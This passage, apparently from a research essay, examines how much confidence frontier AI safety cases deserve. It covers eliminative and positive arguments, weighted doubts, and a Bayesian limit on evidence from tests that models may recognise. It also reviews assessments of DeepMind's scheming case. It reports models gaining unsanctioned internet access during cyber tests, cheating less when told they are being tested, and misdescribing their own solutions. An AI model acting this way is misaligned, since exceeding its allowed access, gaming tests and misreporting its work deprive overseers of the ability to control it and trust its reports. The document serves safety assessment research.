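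### Arguing that a system is safe or that it is not unsafe

Assurance 2.0 requires a search for defeaters, but its finished argument is normally positive rather than eliminative. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with a newly installed electric light. A positive argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so the light works. An eliminative argument starts from the claim that the light is faulty and refutes each reason why it might be.

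One worry about eliminative arguments is that they can contain a logical mistake. Suppose a faulty bulb, switch or wire would make a light faulty. If none of them is faulty, it does not follow that the light works, because something else could be wrong. In this example, a reviewer points out that the light may work today and fail soon afterwards. An eliminative argument needs the extra premise that it lists every reason the claim could be false. A positive argument needs a similar premise, but Assurance 2.0 states it as a separate sideclaim, which reviewers can challenge.

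Evaluators also need to understand why the system is safe, and a record of every objection and reply can make that hard to see. Bloomfield and co-authors quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Their software keeps refuted defeaters as commentary, which readers can show or hide. This approach works only if the design supplies reasons to believe that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding such reasons afterwards may be impossible for systems that use machine learning.

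They also prefer, on philosophical grounds, to show that a system is safe rather than that it is not unsafe, much as some mathematicians accept only proofs that construct the thing they claim exists. But they concede that the distinction is not sharp. Nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument that deals with each hazard in turn shows only that the people making it know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

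The eliminative school's work suggests an answer to each point. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein already treat an incomplete list as a defeater, so the logical objection applies only to careless versions of their method. As for the reader, a brief is persuasive because its author has left out the other side. At BlackBerry QNX, six conventional cases satisfied the auditors but missed more than 20 problems. A regulator who sees only the finished argument cannot tell how hard anyone looked for such problems.

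This last reply is the strongest, although it does not require a wholly eliminative argument. The developers could write a positive argument and also give the regulator the complete record of doubts. Assurance 2.0 allows this, but it also allows the developers to hide the record, and they have the most to gain from hiding it.

### Weighting the doubts instead of counting them

Graydon objected that counting eliminated defeaters gives remote doubts the same weight as serious ones. Probabilities can correct this. In the earlier example of a test report with five doubts, suppose there is a 2% chance that the testers used the wrong version, a 3% chance that they accepted wrong outputs, and a one-in-a-million chance of each of the three remote computer errors. The team that eliminates the three computer errors scores 3|5 but leaves up to 5% doubt, while the team that eliminates the other two doubts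 scores only 2|5 but leaves about three in a million. Splitting a doubt also no longer changes the result. If the 2% consists of a 1.5% chance that someone loaded the wrong file and a 0.5% chance that someone updated the software after the test, the total is still 2%.

Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general version of this sum. The probability that the claim is false is at most the total probability of the residual doubts about the evidence, gaps in the reasoning, and whether each step applies. The result depends on having identified all of those doubts, because weighting the known ones does not account for any that were missed.

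It also requires numbers, some of which can be obtained. A company could plant known defects among its static analysis warnings and measure how often reviewers dismiss them, and operating records may show how often several sensors fail together. But there is no comparable record of how often a particular team misunderstands a particular plant. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on expert review for now, and say that exact figures may be unnecessary as long as the risk is well below the threshold. This weaker requirement is often reasonable. For example, an engineer can be sure that random bit flips are too rare to matter without knowing exactly how rare they are.

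The difficulty returns when a doubt could push the total over the threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept a total doubt of 5%, and the measured doubts add up to 2%. If experts put the chance of a mistaken specification between 0.1% and 1%, the regulator can accept the case without settling the figure. If they put it between 0.1% and 10%, the decision depends on a figure that nobody knows. Unlike a count of doubts, the calculation at least shows which one to investigate. But picking 2% from that range and reporting a total of 4% would hide the disagreement that the regulator most needs to see.

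Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few practitioners in the surveys they cite were enthusiastic about quantitative methods, and that some doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". They hope to reassure these practitioners by using numbers only alongside the other checks. This may reassure them when engineers are comparing two versions of an argument, because an error common to both matters less. But when engineers compare a doubt with a threshold for acceptable risk, nothing offsets the error, and a doubt ten times larger than the experts thought may exceed the threshold.

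## What thin and test-sensitive evidence does to each kind of confidence

A reactor protection system is well suited to statistical testing. Frontier AI models lack most of the properties that make it suitable, and findings from 2026 show how far each assumption behind the 4,603 demands can fail.

### How frontier models break the assumptions of the test

Earlier models can be a poor guide to a new one, which makes it hard to choose a prior. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. When Anthropic then simulated a similar situation, four models from the previous generation took a severely harmful action in 21% to 39% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82%,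 and the later Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A prediction for Mythos 5 based on the four earlier models would have been far too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

The 4,603 successes are evidence only about the version of the software that produced them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their replacements about ten weeks later, on 9 November. Under Littlewood and Strigini's model of ignorance, ten weeks without a failure give an even chance of another ten weeks without one, by which time there may be another new AI model. A popular AI model gets a lot of use in ten weeks, but its successor may behave differently.

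Abilities can also change abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber test, in which models try to break into a simulated network with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that scores on the easy problems in another set of tests rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts have not kept up either. AISI estimates how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to double, and that estimate fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's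 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that developers are actively trying to build many of the capabilities that such a case relies on models lacking.

The reactor's testers matched their mix of demands to real operation, but nobody knows the right mix for a general-purpose model. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training, and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about 1 run in 69 million. In a single AISI cybersecurity challenge, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Neither figure is a probability of failure on demand for ordinary use, because each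 depends on its own mix of tasks. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions that provoked harm in its simulation occur in deployment.

Some users change the proportions on purpose. Unlike a broken coolant pump, they can search for inputs that the software mishandles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyber attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, and no other safeguard intervened, a user would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and repeat successes. A few users may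 exploit a weakness every time they try, even if random testing would expose it only once in a million requests.

Misbehaviour can also be hard to notice. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the set containing the fourth incident. The company also tested a monitor for unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which had described the setting as a simulation. The 4,603 successes would be weak evidence if the testers relied on the software's own account of what it had done to judge each result.

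### Models that recognise tests

A good simulator sends reactor software the same signals as a real fault, so the software has no way to behave better during a test. Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

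These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they notice or act on unprompted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested behaviour on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Some prompts began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

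Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's investigators used tools that interpret a model's internal activity. They judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

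Test recognition undermines a safety case when it hides danger, but it can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation, the model seemed to believe that the situation was fake in some way in every run where it took a severely harmful action. If a model behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a test, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is.

### A limit on what passing can show

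Here, a model is unsafe if the top claim of its safety case is false. Let q be the probability that an unsafe model would pass every test, however many there are. It might do so because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, or because all the tests share a blind spot. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, so repeating the old exercises would not have filled that gap.

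Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model is safe after it passes every test:

odds after = odds before × P(passes all | safe) ÷ P(passes all | unsafe).

The probability that a safe model passes cannot exceed 1, and the probability that an unsafe one passes cannot be less than q. Any number of passes therefore multiplies the odds of safety by at most 1/q. With a prior of 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. If q is 0.2, the tests can multiply them by at most 5, giving 45 to 1, and

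45 ÷ 46 ≈ 97.8%.

To see how soon the limit takes effect, suppose safe models pass every test, a fifth of unsafe models do too, and the other unsafe models fail 1 test in 100. An unsafe model then passes all n tests with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Tests passed | Confidence if q = 0 | Confidence if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| 500 | 99.93% | 97.8% |
| 4,603 | Over 99.9999% | 97.8% |

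After 500 tests, the next 4,103 add almost nothing to confidence. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs q to be at most 1 in 11 to reach 99%, and below 1 in 100 to reach 99.9%. If the assessor starts at 50% and q is 0.2, no amount of testing can raise confidence above 83%.

Conservative Bayesian inference has the same problem, because its bound assumes that a faulty system fails as often in tests as in use. With 90% prior confidence that the system has no faults and 4,603 successful tests, that bound is about 9 failures in a million demands. If a fifth of faulty systems pass every test and then always fail in use, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 46.

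Since nobody knows q exactly, the assessor has to use an average over its possible values. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that q is only 0.01 but sees a 10% chance that the tests are worthless and q is 1. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

Confidence can then rise from 90% to at most 98.8%, whereas a q of 0.01 would have allowed 99.9%.

A perfect record can even lower confidence. If graders sometimes mistake honest work for cheating, a safe model might have only a 10% chance of a perfect record. With q = 0.2, a perfect record would then be at least twice as likely from an unsafe model, and confidence would fall from 90% to 82% or less. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks, the model's cheating rate was about 0% on almost all of them. The few runs that the graders marked as cheating looked at first like grading errors, but closer inspection showed that the model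 had misdescribed its own solutions.

The limit applies to passes, not failures. In an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the capability to cause some harm, the model "passes" by failing at a dangerous task. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network in all 12 runs. Twelve runs are far fewer than 4,603, but they are enough to show that the model has the ability. Twelve failures would have been much weaker evidence that it did not, because a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten would fail 12 in a row 28% of the time, even at full effort. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier and easier AISI network, did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

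Failures outside the planned tests can also outweigh many passes. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Nineteen doubts out of twenty

A list of doubts can hide the same problem. A company might want to use a model as a programming agent and claim that the model will not take any seriously harmful action without permission. Its safety case might list 20 doubts, of which engineers have eliminated 19.

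| Doubts | Number | What eliminated them | Relies on the model behaving the same in tests as in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model might delete data, hide mistakes, leave the systems it may use, and so on | 12 | Results of behavioural tests | Yes |
| The testers might have used the wrong version or lost some of the logs, and so on | 4 | Configuration and storage records | No |
| The agent's account might have access to payments or customer data, and so on | 3 | Inspection of account settings | No |
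| The model recognises tests and behaves better in them | 1 | Nothing yet | Still open |

Engineers have eliminated only seven of the 20 doubts, although the count of 19|20 makes the case look nearly finished. The one open doubt undercuts the step from "the model behaved well in tests" to "the model will behave well in use", and all 12 eliminations in the top row depend on that step. Those 12 doubts therefore stay open until someone resolves the remaining one.

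A regulator could see this from a map that records what each elimination relies on. An arrow would run from the doubt about recognition to each of the 12 doubts it reopens, but not to the other seven. The regulator could start at any open doubt and follow the arrows to see how much of the case it affects. A count doesn't record these dependencies, so it would be the same if the remaining doubt were about a missing signature on one test log.

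Even the count depends on how the author draws the map. If the doubt about recognition appears once, near the top claim, the count is 19|20. If the author instead attaches it to each of the 12 inferences from test results, the 12 original doubts are no longer at the ends of their branches, so they drop out of the count. Twelve open copies of the recognition doubt replace them, giving 7|19 for the same evidence. An author who questions every inference should find this doubt 12 times. The danger is that an author records it once and then relies on the total.

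Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. Under "Limitations", it lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Putting this possibility in a separate list can make it look like one caveat among several, so a reviewer should treat it as a doubt about the claim and ask which other claims rely on the same tests.

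Assessors who use probabilities can make the same mistake. Suppose each of the 12 sets of tests, taken alone, eliminates half of the concerns about the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for diverse support would leave 0.5¹² of them, or about 1 in 4,100. But if a fifth of the concerns involve a model that passes every test, that fifth will remain however many sets of tests the engineers add. Assessors could not tell this from the 12 separate figures of 50%.

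The map can also make the situation look worse than it is, because reopening 12 doubts suggests that the tests achieved nothing. The tests could reduce the doubt about the top claim from 10% to 2.2% if q = 0.2, but only to 9.1% if q = 0.9, and the map would look the same in both cases. A regulator needs the arrows to find the common weakness and at least a rough value of q to judge how much it matters.

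### Evidence that could lower q or close the doubt

None of the measurements so far gives a value for q, and the 0.2 is only an illustration. Li and colleagues measured an ability, while peralice's experiment shows a change in behaviour on one task. Even a large change does not necessarily impose a fixed limit, because that limit comes from unsafe models that never slip during a test. If a model cheated in 34% of runs in use and 7% in tests, its chance of getting through ten independent tests without cheating would be 48%, compared with 1.6% if it cheated at the 34% rate in both. Its chance of getting through 50 tests would be less than 3%. Testers could make up for the difference in behaviour by running about six times as many tests.

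Comparing how a model behaves when it is and isn't told that it is being tested could help to find models that behave differently when they think so. But the comparison would miss a model that had already recognised the test, because it would behave equally well either way. Such recognition is an unlikely explanation for the results of Fable 5.1, which cheated more than half the time in both conditions. A model that never cheated in either condition could be honest, or it could have recognised the test without being told.

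Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. A developer could rerun its tests with those signals suppressed and see whether the model behaves worse. That would address the doubt more directly than asking the model, though the suppression might be incomplete or disturb something else. The experiments establish that awareness can affect behaviour, which is a reason to take q seriously, but they do not yet show that a model that behaves well under suppression will behave well in use. Outside reviewers usually cannot run such experiments on closed models without the developer's help.

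More realistic tests would give models fewer signs that they are being tested. OpenAI researchers propose taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages. The identity of the model that wrote the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the results seemed, so these conversations do not neutrally reproduce real use. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

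The most direct way to estimate q would be to deliberately build unsafe models and see how many pass. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its training tasks, then put it in a simulation based on a real attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so ten independent runs would miss a model like this less than 1% of the time. But Mythos 5 never attacked in the same simulation, although it was responsible for the most serious of the real incidents. The altered model had also learned to cheat on its training tasks, which is different from learning to look safe.

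A better experiment would give testers many unsafe models, built in different ways and including some trained to pass tests, without telling them which models are unsafe. Suppose the testers caught 20 out of 20. By the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule, the chance of missing the next one would be 1 in 22, and the limit on confidence from a 90% prior would rise from 97.8% to 99.5%. This works only if models that become unsafe by accident resemble those that researchers make unsafe on purpose, and there are few accidental examples to compare.

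A developer can also look for evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as evidence that containment works. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If there is a 2.2% chance that the model is unsafe, and containment would fail to stop an unsafe model 5% of the time, the chance of both is about 1 in 900. The 5% has to be the failure rate when the model is unsafe and trying to get out, which may be much higher than the rate at which engineers misconfigure a network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. For a model with that ability, the map needs another arrow, from the doubt about what the model can do to every doubt that containment has closed.

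## Frontier AI safety cases that have been examined for confidence

Teams from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce have published three attempts to judge how much confidence a frontier AI safety case deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0 in February 2025, April 2026 and August 2026. Stephen Barrett led all three projects, and Robin Bloomfield, who developed the method with Rushby, is an author of the last two. People close to the method did this work, so it does not show whether an unconnected team would reach the same conclusions.

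### A number for a cyber inability argument

The 2025 project used a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyber attacks. The template divides this claim into two parts. The first, which a developer can test, is that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous, even without safeguards. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers can't test for attacks that no one has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring for them after release.

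Barrett and colleagues filled in the second half with hypothetical details. In their version, the developer detects any new type of attack within a day, revises the safety case within five days and takes the model offline within one more. No new type of attack in the past has caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so they infer that an AI-enabled one will not do so in seven days either. But the developer's seven days include the day it takes to detect the attack, while the historical seven days start at detection. An attack that went undetected for months could have done most of its damage before then.

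The strongest models of late 2026 can break into hardened test networks unaided, so it would be very hard to make the first half of the argument for them. The exercise still shows how the calculation behaves.

To get probabilities, the team adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Its experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. If the standard deviation of their answers was 10 percentage points or more, the team showed the copies a summary and asked again, for up to five rounds. The final estimate was an average weighted toward copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

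The team first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the concern that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The eighth, for the concern that models might scheme and resist fine-tuning, was 19%. When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

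That is good repeatability, but 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots and can agree on a wrong answer. The Metaculus result also may not carry over. A forecasting question has a deadline and a definite answer, whereas "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, so nobody could check whether 69% was right. A newer model might forecast better, but its answer would be just as impossible to check. The weighting is also odd because it gives the most influence to a copy that ignores what the others say, although the purpose of repeated rounds is to let experts learn from one another.

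For the seven-day claim, the team assumed illustrative values instead of using the panel. Each step has two parts: the support the evidence would give if it were sound, and the confidence that it is sound.

| Step | Support from the evidence | Confidence in the evidence | Confidence in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
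| Take the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% |

If nothing delays the start of each step, multiplying gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22.

The six separate doubts add up to 1.3, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence. Both results are probably too low, because the three steps depend on each other. Their deadlines add up to seven days, but a developer that detects an attack a day late can still meet the overall deadline by revising the safety case faster. The paper mentions this dependence and that the same staff and budget may affect all three steps.

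The team then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the seven-day claim. This part of the argument has seven components: the six in the table and the assumption of no delays. If all seven have the same probability p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Either way, p is about 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for components like these, some of which are predictions about people, such as whether executives would switch off a product that earns money. The calculation holds for any argument with seven independent and necessary parts. The difficulty specific to AI is finding strong enough evidence for each part. The paper leaves open whether a different structure, such as several diverse arguments for one claim, would require less confidence in each part.

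The team also used the product to decide which doubts to address first. If refuting the doubt that attackers may stay hidden raises the first figure in the table from 0.6 to 0.85, confidence in the seven-day claim rises from 22% to 31%. If engineers instead refute the doubt that the company would ignore its emergency procedure under pressure, and this raises its figure from 0.8 to 0.9, confidence reaches only 24%. The first doubt is therefore worth addressing sooner, unless resolving it would take much more work.

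Refuting both would raise confidence to 35%. The remaining 65% of doubt comes from figures such as the 0.7 in the last row, and the team named no defeater that explains them. To reduce that doubt, an engineer would have to ask whoever chose 0.7 what worried them. Assurance 2.0 also treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, and the paper calls any probability attached to such a claim meaningless. By that rule, the 22% can help with planning but cannot inform a decision to release the model.

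### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it both matched the most skilled humans at stealth and had basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. If both premises are true, the developer does not have to show that the model's aims are good.

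*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is based on a review by six people, who each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months, or four person-months in total. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide about deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the one research papers normally face. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

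The reviewers mainly disputed the first premise. Google DeepMind had reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, and that a model under similar oversight could not either. The reviewers countered with two accidents in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

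Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by their definition. It is a strong one because, if an honest mistake can pass ordinary checks and cause that much damage, a model could submit the same change on purpose and would need little stealth to pass it off as a mistake. One example is enough to refute "cannot", but not the weaker claim that such changes rarely get through. If they rarely do, a saboteur who needs thousands of attempts to succeed once may well be caught first. Google DeepMind could have made that weaker claim, but it would then have needed to estimate how often such changes get through.

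The reviewers also looked for routes to harm that require neither ability. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent broad permissions, the agent changes a configuration setting, and a reviewer approves it without seeing the risk. An ordinary change in demand then brings down cloud services used by hospitals and airlines. Because the harm is accidental, the scenario doesn't affect the argument in the body of Google DeepMind's paper, which is only about scheming. But it does count against the broader top claim in the paper's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers recommended narrowing that claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes.

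For the second premise, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked each ability than if it had that ability, and answered in words rather than numbers.

| Claim | How strongly the evidence confirms it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderately |
| The model does worse than humans on them | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
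| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model fails those tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

Confidence is lower in claims about what the model could do in use than in claims about what it did in the tests, partly because the tests overlap. Nine of the 11 awareness tests check whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. If a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail a test as a model with it, 11 independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048, and raise an assessor's confidence from 50% to 99.95%. Three would multiply the odds by 8 and raise confidence to 89%. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and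 in one of the others, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

The reviewers published no numerical scores, even in the appendices. They explain that the necessary probabilities were highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence were not independent, and that the main disagreement was over whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did the scoring found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They still recommend trying it if there is time.

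Even with a perfect set of scores, a decision-maker would have had more to do. Someone who was 99% sure that a model of that generation lacked top human-level stealth would still be at least that sure after seeing weak evidence for it. The review therefore gives good reason to think that the published tests do not establish the conclusion, but much less reason to think the conclusion is false.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had named. The company considered these ten important but expected the case to hold in the near future anyway, and it did not estimate the risk they posed. The other ten include that a prompt might give the model the awareness it lacks, and that the pass mark for the awareness tests is arbitrary. The overlap does not indicate how many defeaters both teams missed, because the reviewers had read the company's list before writing theirs.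 With so many defeaters unresolved, the reviewers did not attempt an overall confidence assessment, as Assurance 2.0 requires.

They did write three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The first is directed at its reliance on human oversight. The second is that testing a finished model is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as whether it controls changes between versions and whether the model could have tampered with the software that tests it. The third is about the tests themselves, and includes the point that a model may have situational awareness but choose not to act on it, as it might if it recognised a test.

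That third counter-case also contains a weak argument. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of about one in a billion, which black-box testing cannot demonstrate. They do not say whether they mean per hour, per task or per deployment, or derive the figure for this system. The regulators of Sizewell B accepted a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for software in a nuclear reactor because the plant did not depend on that software alone.

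None of the counter-cases is an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause harm. They are more like a defence lawyer's attack on the prosecution's evidence than the rival accounts that relative plausibility compares. The accident and sabotage scenarios are closer to rival accounts, but the reviewers rated their plausibility only in phrases such as "low-to-moderate".

It is hard to say how much the formal method contributed. The reviewers say many of the problems were already evident in their first, unstructured reading, at least once they had pooled their notes. But they had studied the method for a week before that reading, so it was not a fair comparison. They also lost some early points, such as the objection that the ability to scheme may be partial rather than all or nothing.

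Access to the developer also matters. Google DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with the reviewers. Several of their doubts were therefore requests for information. For example, they did not know whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, a question the developer might have answered by email. The reviewers say the closest work to their own is METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. One difference the reviewers give is their own limited engagement with the developer.

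### A target of 1 in 10,000

Companies that buy access to a frontier model may want to rely on its developer's safety case, as a carmaker relies on the documents that come with a braking component. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. More broadly, they wanted a way to check that decision-makers understand the cases they approve, now that AI can produce convincing documents that nobody has thought through. Over 12 weeks, four people playing the roles of safety expert and decision-maker had to decide whether a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 should write the robots' software.

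Google DeepMind's case was little help because it assumed oversight that exists inside Google but that customers do not receive with the model. The reviewers also read it as concerning harm of $1 billion or more, whereas RobotCorp could not tolerate a loss of $10 million. The team therefore wrote its own top claim, that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divided the 1 in 10,000 limit among the possible sources of harm.

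| Source of harm | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, by other routes | No figure |

The first three rows add up to exactly 1 in 10,000, so the top claim holds only if the last row is zero. The team notes that it had not yet set the split between the two kinds of scheming, but it had already given the robots' software the whole allowance. Such an error is easy to find and correct once the figures are in a table, but no one could have seen it if the team had written only that each risk must be "very low".

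The team also recorded, as one of its 18 defeaters, that the target had no derivation and no assessment of confidence. RobotCorp's starting requirement was a very low risk of physical harm, and nothing in the case connects that phrase to 1 in 10,000. Over a year, the target allows a risk of about 1 in 2,500, which the company might or might not accept for its customers' workers.

The missing confidence assessment matters just as much. If RobotCorp's engineers were 99% sure they had met the target, and the probability of harm were 1 in 100 if they were wrong, the overall probability of harm would be about 1 in 5,000, twice the target. The team rated this defeater only "moderate", and six others "high". It also judged the case too immature for a confidence assessment. This was sensible, because most of the evidence was still "to be gathered" and any percentage would have been a guess.

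The list of defeaters had a larger effect. Just one of the 18 had been eliminated, and only because the team had withdrawn the assumption it attacked. Eleven concerned the argument, inherited from Google DeepMind, that the agent lacks the ability to scheme. The team plans to delete that argument, which would remove those 11 defeaters from the list and greatly increase the proportion eliminated without any new evidence. In this case the improvement would be partly deserved, since an argument's weaknesses don't affect a conclusion that no longer relies on it. But the remaining arguments would have to support the conclusion on their own.

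Because so many doubts remained open, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision-maker's question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This is reasonable, and a real company might well do the same. But the company in their case is fictional and loses nothing by waiting, and they acknowledge that they did not compare the cost of the extra work with the benefit of faster programming. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, such as planting an error in the case to see whether the decision-maker found it, but they did not run them.

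### Evidence from before the tests

Google DeepMind's case depends almost entirely on what a finished model did in tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this is typical of frontier AI and departs from the purpose of safety cases. In established industries, engineers begin the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a model is safe to release because they looked for problems at the end of development and found none.

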